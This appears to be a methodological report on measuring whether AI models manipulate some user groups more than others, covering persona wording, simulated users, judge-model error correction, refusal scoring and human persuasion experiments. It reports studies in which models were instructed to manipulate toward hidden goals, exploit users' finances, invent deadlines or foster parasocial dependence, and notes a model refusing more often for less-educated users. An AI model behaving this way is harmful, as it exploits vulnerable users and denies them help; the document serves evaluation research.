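
Suppose paraphrases of the same persona produce manipulation rates with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the evaluator writes one prompt for each of two personas, the difference between their rates has a standard error of √(6² + 6²), or 8.5 points, from wording alone, no matter how many conversations the evaluator runs. Writing ten paraphrases of each persona reduces this to 2.7 points. Using the same ten sentence templates for both personas reduces it further, because any effect a template has on both personas cancels out of the difference.

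Evaluators should choose the wordings before they see any results. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), a study of bias in AI-written software, first compared several prompting strategies to find one that reliably reveals demographic markers, then used it throughout. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can react to a user's identity, but it tends to overstate how strongly the model usually reacts. For example, if a trait has no average effect, and the gap varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points, the largest gap among five wordings will average 4.7 points.

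A placebo persona controls for the presence of a description. It matches the real persona in length, format and tone, but its details are unrelated to the trait. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to conversations, using matched five-exchange dialogues for each of 50 scenarios. In one version, every user message contains a hint of age, race or gender, such as a food or a hobby. The neutral version replaces the hints with fillers unrelated to identity and keeps the assistant's messages the same.

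A placebo avoids the contradictions that a mismatched persona can introduce, but a neutral detail is hard to find. Saying that someone parks on the street, for instance, suggests that they live in a city and have a car. Testing several placebos will show whether the choice of placebo affects the results.

### Explicit labels and implicit cues

An evaluator can signal the same trait with a label ("the user is 74") or with implicit cues such as a name, a dialect or earlier conversations. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in 14.8 million prompts asking three models for health, salary or legal advice. For every question, it measured how much each cue changed the answer compared with a prompt containing no cue. The changes were almost identical when the same type of cue signalled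 a Black user and a White user (a correlation of 0.98), but less similar when different types of cue signalled the same race (a correlation of 0.66). The changes therefore depended more on how race was signalled than on which race was signalled.

The direction of the racial gap also varied between cues. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave gaps in opposite directions, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. An evaluator who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction in 32.4% of cases.

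Tonneau and colleagues found two reasons, one of which is that models often fail to detect implicit cues. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of users with an explicit label as Black, but under 2% of users whose only cue was their earlier conversations. If an implicit cue produces no gap, the model may not have detected the trait, which is worth checking by asking it to guess the trait in a separate test.

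The other reason is that cues change the language of the prompt. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries that were $1,239 higher when it inferred that the user was Black rather than White, and $254 lower for each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the prompt. A five-grade difference between two prompts would therefore matter about as much as the inferred race. OLMo-2, one of the smaller models, never identified African American English as a sign of a Black user, yet it showed the largest dialect gaps of the three.

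Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested six persona cues on seven models, with five variations of each cue. For each cue, they compared responses by age, gender and race on eight tasks, for a total of 24 comparisons. Names in the system prompt produced significant differences in 1 of the 24, human-written conversation histories in 9, and explicit labels in the user's message in 20. The tests treated responses as independent although each persona had only five variations, so some of these differences may be due to the particular names or conversations used.

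Weeber and colleagues suggest that the models may have taken an explicit label as a request for a tailored answer. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) offers another possible reason, that labels may be more closely tied to stereotypes in the training data. Labels are therefore best for testing whether a model treats a group differently once the prompt states who the user is, while implicit cues are better for testing whether it does so in ordinary use. Evaluators should use both and, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend, report the results for each cue separately, along with the range across cues.

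### Can a matched prompt describe a user who doesn't exist?

A good objection to this matching is that real traits come with styles and topics. If older people ask about savings more often and write longer messages, a 74-year-old who writes exactly like a 29-year-old and asks the same questions may be rare. Matching everything except the stated age could also remove the differences that lead to older people being harmed. Tonneau and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more realistic cues bring in more features that could explain the result.

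The two approaches answer different questions, and the factorial results can answer both if the evaluator knows how often real users ask about each topic. Suppose older users ask about savings 60% of the time and phones 40%, while younger users ask about savings 20% of the time and phones 80%. With the rates in the table above, older users encounter manipulation in 35.6% of conversations and younger users in 26.8%, a gap of 8.8 points. If both groups asked about savings 40% of the time, the gap would be 2.8 points. So the model's reaction to age accounts for 2.8 points of the gap, and the difference in topics accounts for the other 6.

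The 8.8-point gap is the relevant figure for deciding who needs protection, because older users encounter that extra manipulation whatever its cause. The breakdown matters more for deciding what to fix, because stopping the model from reacting to age would remove less than a third of the gap. A developer would do better to start with conversations about savings.

The original comparison of Margaret and Dan gave neither figure. Its 18-point difference rests on the assumption that every older user asks about savings and no younger user does. A realistic bundle has to come from data on real users, such as conversation logs, because a writer's idea of a typical 74-year-old is likely to contain the stereotypes that the evaluation is supposed to detect.

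## Do simulated users respond like the people they portray?

Even when a persona is drawn from real conversation logs, a language model plays it, and that model may not respond as the people in the logs would. Researchers can therefore use simulated users to compare how the tested model treats different personas. To learn how much it would influence real members of those groups, they also need to check the simulated difference between groups against one measured in people.

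### The tested model reacts to the simulator

Even claims about treatment depend partly on the simulator, because the tested model replies to what the simulated user writes. Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulative tactics in public-policy conversations with people and with synthetic participants played by a model. The table shows the share of the tested model's replies that contained at least one tactic.

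| Instructions to the tested model | People | Synthetic participants |
|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative tactics to reach a hidden goal | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Reach a hidden goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The rates are more than twice as high with synthetic participants as with real ones. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because the two groups interact differently with the model. But they don't say whether the tested model had the same prompts in both settings, and they mention that, with no people exposed, they could prompt it to act more adversarially than was acceptable in the human studies. More adversarial prompts could therefore explain some or all of the gap.

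Explicit instructions increase manipulation with both synthetic participants and people. The increase is larger with synthetic participants when measured in points (42 versus 22), but larger with people when measured as a ratio (3.4 versus 2.9).

A simulator that inflates rates can still give the right ratio between groups if it inflates every group's rate by the same factor. If the true rates are 10% and 15% and the simulator doubles both, the ratio stays the same, although the gap grows from 5 points to 10. If the true rate is 10% in both groups but the simulator doubles one and triples the other, it produces a 10-point gap where there is no real difference.

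### Do simulated users give way too easily?

MakeMePay is an OpenAI test in which one model tries to persuade another to hand over money. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for people while testing LLMimic, a tutorial in which participants act as a language model in training. Among participants who watched a video on the history of AI instead of taking the tutorial, 32.4% agreed to pay. Fan and colleagues contrast this with the rate of up to 57% that OpenAI reported when both parties were models, and suggest that tests between models may overestimate how easily people are persuaded.

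The two figures are not directly comparable. Participants knew that they would not lose real money, which probably made them more willing to pay, but the video group's trust in AI had just fallen from 4.91 to 4.54 on a seven-point scale, which may have made them less willing. The persuading model also tailored its messages to each participant's demographics. With about 44 people per scenario in the video group, the 95% interval around 32.4% runs from roughly 21% to 47%. The result is a reason to suspect that simulated users are too compliant, but it doesn't reliably estimate by how much, and it doesn't compare user groups.

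In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared people with simulated users more directly. GPT-5 argued against each participant's initial position, and participants rated their belief after every message. The researchers then had simulated users take part in similar conversations, and a judge model scored each conversation from 0 to 100 for how human it looked. Conversations with real participants scored 80.0, and those with an ordinary language model playing the user scored 64.7.

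A third kind of simulated user scored 81.3. It stored its beliefs as probabilities, updated them with a formula after each argument, and used a language model only to interpret the arguments and write its replies. A naive persuader moved the ordinary simulated user 7.6 points towards its position but moved the formula-based one 6.9 points away. The choice of simulator also changed how several leading models ranked as persuaders. However, the formula-based users can't be used to find out who is vulnerable, because the researchers assigned each one a susceptibility to logic, emotion or authority.

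Simulated users may also respond to different tactics than real people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses online discussions in which the person who posted an opinion confirms whether a reply changed it. Models gave less weight to emotional appeals than those people did, and more to signals of credibility. All the models were also more resistant when they judged the exchange as an observer than when they played the person.

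A mismatch like this can reverse a group comparison. Suppose the tested model makes emotional appeals to older users and cites experts to younger ones. If emotional appeals move real people by 12 points and expert citations move them by 8, older people shift 4 points more than younger people. If the same tactics move simulated users by 6 and 14 points, simulated older users shift 8 points less than simulated younger ones.

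### How the persona's construction changes the answer

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the people in 15 published studies of how people handle online security and privacy. Its benchmark, SP-ABCBench, has 30 tests and scores agreement with the human results from 0 to 100. Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64, and larger or newer models were not reliably better.

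These scores are less reassuring than they look for the 11 tests of behaviour, because simulated participants who ignored the experimental treatment completely would still score 50. The published formula also gives higher scores to larger effects in the right direction, regardless of the size of the human effect. If a treatment makes people 1.4 times as likely to disclose something, a simulator that reproduces this exactly scores 54, while one that exaggerates it to 10 times scores 75.

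Li and colleagues found that simulated users' responses can depend on how their personas are built. In one test, they examined whether people give a website more genuine information when it links to a privacy policy. With personas that described general attitudes to privacy, 99 or 100 out of 100 simulated users gave fake details with or without the link. With personas tailored to the scenario, all 100 gave fake details without the link and only 21 did with it, which Li and colleagues describe as close to the human result.

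In another test, tailoring lowered the score instead. Real people disclose more to a casual online quiz than to a professional-looking survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76 when personas listed only demographic details, but 1 when the researchers tailored them, because the tailored users distrusted the quiz and trusted the survey. An evaluator can't assume that a persona-writing method that worked for one kind of persuasion will work for another.

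### Too little variation within a group

People who share a trait still react very differently. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, a clustering method divided 84 participants into a group of 44 people, who moved by an average of about 4 points out of 100, and a group of 40, who moved by an average of about 44 points. The method would have produced clusters even if reactions varied smoothly, so these may not be two distinct types of people. A simulator in which every user moved by about 23 points would match the overall average but resemble few of the participants.

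Language models tend to lose this variation. Li and colleagues asked 759 simulated people whether they shred or burn personal documents. On a five-point scale, 461 gave the highest answer when their personas described general attitudes to security and privacy, and 754 did when the personas were tailored. The standard deviation fell from 0.73 to 0.10, so a 0.1-point gap between two groups would be 0.14 standard deviations with the general personas and about 1 with the tailored ones.

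*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes the same problem in economic games. Human choices tend to form several peaks, which suggests subgroups with different habits, while models' choices usually form only one. Yet a randomly chosen model answer was, on average, more typical of human answers than a randomly chosen person's answer. A test of whether individual answers look human can therefore favour a simulator that gives every simulated user the most common answer.

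The next table shows how lost variation affects a comparison. It adds a simulator to the earlier example, in which beliefs shift by an average of 8 points in group A and 12 in group B. The simulator gets both averages right but has a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 20.

| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random member of B moves further than a random member of A | 56% | 71% |
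| Share of A that moves more than 10 points | 46% | 34% |
| Share of B that moves more than 10 points | 54% | 66% |
| Users per group needed to detect the difference in average shift (80% power) | 392 | about 25 |

The 4-point difference is real, but the simulation makes the groups look much more distinct than they are. With a cut-off of 10 points, the groups differ by 31 percentage points in the simulation, compared with 8 among real people. Reporting the difference in points, or dividing it by a standard deviation measured in people, avoids part of this exaggeration.

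### Differences that people do not show

A simulator can also get the averages wrong by acting out a stereotype. Suppose a model's arguments move older and younger people by 10 points each, but the simulator plays older users as trusting and younger ones as sceptical, so the simulated users move by 16 and 8 points. The evaluator finds an 8-point interaction that doesn't exist in people. Running more personas only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer. Removing words such as "trusting" from the prompt may not help either, because the simulator can apply the stereotype without them.

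*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of ways to validate simulations, reports that models gave significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model. Some of these may be real effects that the human studies missed. Low variation in simulated responses would also make significant results more common, even without stereotyping.

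An earlier experiment on framing, in which people choose differently when the same options are described in different words, is a closer parallel to unequal susceptibility. The researchers expected an interaction, with economists showing a weaker framing effect than laypeople. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) reports that only one of the tested models reproduced this interaction, so simulation can hide group differences as well as produce false ones.

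### Validating the interaction

Researchers often validate a simulator on effects already measured in people and then use it to predict new ones. To support claims about unequal susceptibility, they need to validate the interaction, which is the difference in the manipulation's effect between groups. This invented example applies the same test to the people and both simulators.

| | Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Average effect | Interaction (B − A) |
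|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 points | 14 points | 10 points | +8 points |
| Simulator 1 | 14 points | 6 points | 10 points | −8 points |
| Simulator 2 | 16 points | 24 points | 20 points | +8 points |

Simulator 1 gives the right average effect but shows the wrong group as more susceptible. Simulator 2 gives twice the true average effect but gets the interaction right. An evaluator who compared only the averages would choose Simulator 1. Matching the distribution of answers isn't enough either, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states in its title.

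To compare simulated users with people, researchers give both the same persuasion, control condition and outcome measure. They subtract the human interaction from the simulated one and calculate a confidence interval for the difference. In the phone-contract experiment, the human interaction was 6 points with a standard error of 4.3. If the simulated interaction were 15 points with a standard error of 2, the difference would be 9 points, with an interval from about 0 to 18, so the simulation could be nearly right or could overstate the interaction by about 18 points.

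An equivalence test of the discrepancy, with a margin of 5 points, would need about 12,500 people for an 80% chance of passing, even if the simulator were exactly right and its estimate had no uncertainty. Researchers who run a study that large will already have a good measurement of the difference between those two groups, so validation is useful only if the simulator can then be trusted with other groups or topics. They should set aside some human results to test that. They also need to repeat the check after changing the simulator, the way they build personas, or the kind of persuasion.

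### What simulation is good for

Simulation lets researchers run tests that would be too large or too harmful to run on people. *CogManip* compares 13 models in 13,000 four-turn conversations, with GPT-4o playing every user. Its scenarios include emotional coercion and the exploitation of psychological weaknesses, which no real person had to experience. Using one simulator also prevents differences between simulators from affecting the comparison between models.

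*CogManip* cautions that its simulated users may not capture the "unpredictable emotional fluctuations, genuine irrationality, and complex resistance mechanisms" of real people. This matters most for the benchmark's resistance index, which scores how well the simulated user keeps its independent judgement. Of the 15 strategies, emotional blackmail had the strongest association with low resistance (a correlation of −0.81). But in Akbulut and colleagues' study of human participants, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change. The studies used different tasks and measures, and both results are correlations, but the contrast is a good reason not to read the index as a measure of human susceptibility.

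Current models are fairly good at staying in character. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models long user profiles and tested whether one trait guided their choices when the task didn't mention it, such as whether a vegan persona ordered a vegan meal. The best model kept to the trait in 84.7% of tasks. Models were less consistent when the same task appeared as a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop application. Depending on the model, only 37.9% to 64.3% of tasks were passed in all four formats. But the benchmark measures faithfulness to the written persona, not resemblance to people. Real people are often inconsistent, so a perfectly faithful simulator could still vary less than they do.

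Simulated users can also help researchers prepare a human study. *UnexpectedParrots* generates 50 personas for a chosen population and checks whether they interpret a question differently, without treating any single persona as authoritative. Li and colleagues consider simulations useful for suggesting possible problems but too inaccurate to estimate effect sizes.

If a model invents deadlines in 40% of conversations with simulated users in debt and 10% of those with other simulated users, its developer has reason to fix that behaviour without waiting for an experiment on whether people in debt are more likely to believe the deadlines.

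## Can the scoring create a difference between groups?

Whether the users are real or simulated, an evaluation needs a way to decide which of the tested model's replies are manipulative. Most evaluations use a judge model, and judge models make mistakes. If the judge makes more mistakes on one group's conversations, it can create a difference between groups that isn't in the replies.

### Equal behaviour, unequal errors

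Suppose a model manipulates in 10% of its replies to both group A and group B. The judge catches 90% of the manipulative replies in each group, but it wrongly flags 2% of the clean replies in group A and 10% in group B. This might happen if many people in group B are in debt, and the judge mistakes real payment deadlines in clean replies for false urgency.

| Per 1,000 replies | Group A | Group B |
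|---|---|---|
| Manipulative replies | 100 | 100 |
| Manipulative replies flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Clean replies wrongly flagged | 18 | 90 |
| Observed manipulation rate | 10.8% | 18.0% |

The judge correctly labels about 97% of replies in group A and 90% in group B, so many evaluators would call it accurate. Yet with 1,000 independent replies per group, the false gap of 7.2 points is 4.6 standard errors from zero. False alarms have a large effect because clean replies outnumber manipulative ones by nine to one.

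A judge's sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of manipulative replies that it flags, and its specificity (*Sp*) is the share of clean replies that it leaves alone. If *θ* is the true manipulation rate, the observed rate is *θSe* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *Sp*). Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, a 1978 method that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to judge models:

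true rate = (observed rate + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

For group A this is (0.108 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.088/0.88, or 10%. For group B it is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08/0.80, also 10%.

Error rates that are the same in both groups can't create a gap on average, but they shrink a real one. If the true rates of manipulation are 10% and 20%, and sensitivity and specificity are 90% in both groups, the observed rates are 18% and 26%. Unequal sensitivity can hide a gap completely. With the same true rates, if the judge detects 90% of the manipulation in the first group but only 40% in the second, with 2% false alarms in both, the observed rates are 10.8% and 9.6%.

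### Validating the judge within each group

To use the correction, an evaluator needs a separate set of human-labelled replies from each group. If the evaluator in the first example instead validates the judge on an equal mixture of both groups, they get a single specificity of 94%. Correcting both groups' rates with that figure gives 5.7% for group A and 14.3% for group B. The false gap grows from 7.2 to 8.6 points because the correction divides it by 0.84.

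The correction also widens the confidence interval, since the labelled sample gives only estimates of the judge's error rates. For *n* judged replies, *m*₁ labelled manipulative replies and *m*₀ labelled clean ones, the squared standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

where *p* is the observed rate. Suppose people label 200 clean and 100 manipulative replies from each group, and the judge scores 1,000. Before correction, the 95% interval for the difference extends 3.1 points either side of 7.2. After correction it extends 6.4 points either side of zero. Judging an unlimited number of replies would reduce that only to 5.2 points, so the evaluator should spend any remaining money on human labels.

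Most of those labels should go to clean replies. In group B, uncertainty about the specificity contributes about 40 times as much variance as uncertainty about the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot of about ten replies of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. The labelled sample doesn't need the same share of manipulative replies as the evaluation, so evaluators can add extra manipulative replies. They have to assume that the judge makes the same errors on these as on the replies being evaluated.

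Akbulut and colleagues validated their judge on 499 model replies from 271 conversations, some synthetic and some from earlier versions of their human studies. Crowd workers supplied 5,401 annotations of individual tactics, and experts and the research team added more. Because all of this material was about public policy, they measured manipulative tactics only in the public-policy experiment and not in finance or health. Researchers should likewise validate a judge on each user group before using it to compare them, but this requires far more labels. If 499 replies came equally from three countries and 9% contained a tactic, each country would have only about 15 replies for estimating the judge's sensitivity.

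Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that significance tests on raw judge scores give too many false positives. Many researchers skip the correction because their judge agrees closely with people, but for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one group becomes statistically significant.

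Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which also works for ratings. The simplest version adds the average human-minus-judge difference on a random labelled subset to the judge's average score for a group. If the judge's averages are 1.4 for group A and 1.8 for group B, and human scores on the labelled replies average 0.2 lower than the judge's in A and 0.6 lower in B, both corrected averages are 1.2. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, the method is worthwhile when the squared correlation between human and judge scores is at least 0.4, and the judge is too poor to use when it is below 0.2.

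Both corrections assume the human labels are correct. If annotators more readily label a response as manipulative when the user is old, the corrected scores will have the same bias.

### Two judges, eight models and four personas

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clear test of how much results depend on the judge. Its benchmark measures whether models encourage parasocial attachment, in which a user treats a chatbot as a friend or partner and comes to depend on it. A language model plays one of four personas: Jamie, a 22-year-old student; Sofia, a 34-year-old writer; Priya, a 41-year-old lawyer; and Ray, a 58-year-old widower.

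The simulated user follows one of five scripts for up to 12 turns. In three of them, the user gradually escalates one behaviour: treating the model as a conscious being, expressing attachment to it, or handing it decisions. The fourth script combines all three, and the fifth is a control without escalation. Eight models and five runs of every combination gave 800 conversations. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply on seven signals, from 0 (keeps a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively reinforces the attachment).

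Across all 800 conversations, the judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80. Within a single model, the correlation averaged only 0.47 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.82. The pooled figure is high mainly because the models differ so much that judges can agree on which models score higher, even if they disagree about how to rank one model's conversations. A comparison between conditions or personas within one model depends on the within-model correlation.

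The judges' disagreement changed the findings. Singh and colleagues preregistered 24 comparisons to test whether each of the three single escalations raised the matching score in each of the eight models. They found significant increases in 22 comparisons with Claude as judge, but in only 12 with GPT-5.2. The judges reached opposite conclusions in 10 comparisons, and in 7 of those the estimated effects had opposite signs.

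The two judges used the bottom of the scale differently. Claude scored 52.4% of replies as 0, while GPT-5.2 did so for only 8.9% and tended to give a 1 instead. Suppose a model keeps a firm distance in the control conversations and becomes neutral under escalation. Claude's scores would rise from 0 to 1, but GPT-5.2 might give a 1 both times, which would show no effect. A rank correlation can't detect this, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

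The order of the eight models is the most reliable result, because it was nearly identical with both judges (a correlation of 0.98). The size of the differences depended on the judge. The highest-scoring model's average was 7.1 times the lowest with Claude as judge and 2.4 times with GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4 also played all the users, and the two models from its developer had the lowest scores. Favouritism by the Claude judge is unlikely to explain this, since GPT-5.2 ranked the models in almost the same order.

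The personas accounted for 3.1% of the variance in overall scores that the model and script did not explain, and for 4.2% to 4.9% on the three component scores. Singh and colleagues had decided in advance to call the persona's influence negligible only if its standard deviation was below 15% of the residual standard deviation. It was 20% for the overall score and 24% to 26% for the components, so they describe the influence as minor.

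Four personas are too few to support even that description. A standard deviation estimated from four values is so imprecise that, by a rough calculation, the true figure for the overall score could be anywhere from 11% to 74%. The analysis also used only the Claude judge's scores, and it measured whether a persona scored higher on average across all models and scripts. It did not test the interaction, such as whether escalation affected replies to Ray more than replies to Jamie.

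One scoring rule could create differences between personas by itself. For the three signals about dependence, ordinary empathy towards a visibly distressed user earns a 1 instead of a 0. This is a sensible way to reserve scores of 2 and 3 for replies that encourage dependence. But a persona who is often distressed will score higher than a cheerful one even if the model encourages dependence in neither. Subtracting each persona's control score removes this difference only if the persona is equally distressed in both conditions. Singh and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2 applied the rule to all seven signals, which would explain why it rarely gave zeros.

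### When the judge knows who the user is

The distress rule makes the score depend on the user as well as the reply. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues did this deliberately in *Safe for Whom?* (2026). They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and personal finance, without telling them anything about the user. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without a user profile and then with profiles of users of low, medium or high vulnerability. The table shows the average ratings for GPT-5, and results for the other two models were similar.

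| Topic | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Finance | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

The answers were identical in every column, so the differences can't come from how the models treated different users. Kempermann and colleagues conclude that judges without profiles overlook risks to vulnerable people. In one example that supports this well, a 17-year-old who has recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia asks how to lose weight without a gym. The advice in the answer is to weigh herself once or twice a week and eat less, which is ordinary for most adults but could trigger a relapse in her.

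But part of the difference comes from the judge's instructions, which Kempermann and colleagues printed in an earlier version of the paper, *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*. The judge first rates how likely and how severe harm would be for the particular user. The instructions then allow the final score to be one point higher for users with low vulnerability and one point lower for users with high vulnerability. This counts vulnerability twice and could account for up to 2 points of the gap between the two groups. The observed gaps for GPT-5 were 2.4 points for health and 2.6 for finance.

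The same rule complicates their second experiment, which added up to five facts about the user to the question. Ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, leaving a gap of roughly one point between ratings with and without the profile, which a one-point deduction would be enough to produce. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the judge against human experts, and advise caution about the exact numbers. Their case studies are still good evidence that the same advice can be riskier for some people, but the ratings don't show how much riskier.

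Rerunning the judge without the one-point adjustments would show how much they affect the scores. An evaluator can also give the judge a reply that is equally harmless to everyone, such as a library's opening hours, and attach each profile in turn. If the score falls for the vulnerable profiles, the judge is applying a stricter standard to them.

Whether the judge should see a user's profile depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model manipulates older users more, the judge should apply the same standard to every reply, so it should read the conversation without a label for the user's group. It still needs the conversation because some tactics are invisible without it. In the airline case from Jiang and colleagues, a judge can see that the assistant exploited the customer's tight finances only after reading what she disclosed. If the claim is that the same reply does more harm to older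 users, the judge needs to know their circumstances, and a lower safety score then measures their exposure to harm, not the model's behaviour towards them.

### Scoring refusals as zero or leaving them out

A model told to persuade someone may refuse, and evaluators have to decide how to score the refusal. Dementaviciute and colleagues, who compared nine persuasion tests on fifteen models, found no common practice for this. Five of the seven academic studies behind the tests don't mention refusals.

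The researchers scored a refusal as zero, meaning no persuasive effect, then repeated the analysis without refusals and empty replies. Across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average rank correlation between tests rose from 0.252 to 0.342. Including those replies had therefore lowered the average correlation by about a quarter. More than half of the change came from one model on one test. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game in which the persuader must trick someone into saying a secret word, so it scored zero there regardless of its ability.

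Scoring refusals as zero measures how persuasive a model is as deployed, with its safeguards, while excluding refusals measures how persuasive it is when it doesn't refuse. The choice can reverse a comparison between personas, as in this invented example of a model told to sell a loan.

| | Persona in debt | Persona with savings |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Model refuses | 60 | 10 |
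| Model tries to persuade | 40 | 90 |
| Simulated user accepts | 24 | 36 |
| Success rate, refusals scored as zero | 24% | 36% |
| Success rate, refusals excluded | 60% | 40% |

Scoring refusals as zero makes the persona with savings look more at risk, because the model usually declines to pressure the persona in debt. Excluding refusals makes the persona in debt look more at risk, which a developer needs to know if someone might remove or bypass the safeguards. An evaluator who publishes only the first rate hides how much the persona in debt relies on refusals, and one who publishes only the second hides the protection that refusals provide.

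The second rate also has a selection problem. The 40 remaining conversations with the persona in debt may involve different scenarios from the 90 with the other persona. If the model refused the scenarios in which the loan was hardest to sell, 60% is too high an estimate of its success across all scenarios. Comparing only scenarios in which the model tried with both personas avoids this, but the result doesn't cover the other scenarios. Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that developers can also test a model before its final safety training, when it refuses less.

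Indirect refusals are harder to count. In a test that asks for a paragraph supporting a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the claim. When Dementaviciute and colleagues scored only the paragraphs that argued for the claim, the model's success rate was 91%, compared with a median of 63% across models. A model that corrects false claims for one user group but supports them for another would appear less persuasive with the first group, and counting explicit refusals would not reveal the reason.

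Refusals also affect measures of propensity, where they count as non-manipulative replies. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude Opus refused more often when users were less educated non-native speakers. On a manipulation score, those extra refusals would make the model look slightly better with the users it was failing to help. Reporting each group's refusal rate separately avoids this.

### Conversations that end early

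Conversations of different lengths cause a similar problem. Suppose a model manipulates in 10% of its replies during the first four turns and 30% during the next eight, whoever the user is. If group A's conversations last 4 turns and group B's last 12, the average rates per reply are 10% and 23%. This difference comes entirely from conversation length, because the model manipulates both groups at the same rate at any given turn.

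In the CoMPASS benchmark, the simulated user could stop early if the model repeatedly refused to go along with the escalation or accepted it so completely that nothing was left to escalate. Each model had 80 conversations with escalation. Of these, 71 of Claude Haiku 4.5's ended in refusal, and 74 of Gemini 3 Flash's ended in complete acceptance. Averaging only the turns that took place handles both kinds of ending the same way.

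Singh and colleagues checked whether this mattered by scoring the missing turns as zero after a refusal and as the conversation's highest score after complete acceptance. The ratio of the highest model average to the lowest rose from 7.1 to 9.2, and only one of the 24 preregistered comparisons, GPT-5 under the dependence script, lost statistical significance. Its estimated effect grew from 0.28 to 0.33 points, but its corrected p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.053 because the filled-in scores varied more.

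Filling in scores works here because the reason for stopping is known. When real people leave, the evaluator often can't tell whether they were resisting, bored or already convinced. Comparing groups at the same turn removes the effect of conversation length, but only among the people still talking, who may be the most receptive to the model. So the evaluator also needs to report how many people in each group had left by that turn.

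## What have experiments with people found about who is more susceptible?

A judge's errors matter less when the outcome is what participants themselves believe, choose or sign. Several randomised experiments have measured such outcomes after conversations with a language model. They estimate the average effect of persuasion well, but their main articles contain no direct test of whether the effect relative to control differs by age, sex or education.

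Overlapping teams from Oxford, other universities and the UK AI Security Institute ran three of the projects, recruiting adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models that argued for positions on 707 British political issues (the attitude study). *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested models that asked people to sign real petitions (the petition study). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders, including champion debaters (the debater study).

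*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the fourth project and the only one designed around manipulation. Participants chose between products or ways of coping with an emotional problem, then discussed the options with GPT-4o. Some got a neutral assistant, while others got one with a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, with or without a list of manipulative tactics.

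| Study | Participants | Average effect | Traits examined | Interaction with persuasion tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude study | 76,977 | 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale | Initial disagreement | Not in the main article |
| Petition study | 14,779 | 12.8 and 19.7 points more signing in two experiments | Prior support | Yes, as an exploratory analysis |
| Debater study | 6,923 | 13.9 points on a 0–100 scale | 14 traits and attitudes | Only for AI's lead over human persuaders |
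| Sabour and colleagues | 233 | About 30 points more shifts to harmful options | 22 traits and other characteristics | No |

### Opponents change their minds, supporters act

In the attitude study, the average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position. Hackenburg and colleagues give no interval for the difference. If half the participants disagreed, the other half moved by only about 3.6 points. Some of that gap is probably a ceiling effect, since people who already agreed had less room to move.

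The debater study found a difference in the same direction. AI outperformed human persuaders by 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and by 3.7 points among those at the 75th. The interaction was significant after correction for 14 tests (p < 0.001), though a ceiling effect may again explain part of it, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge.

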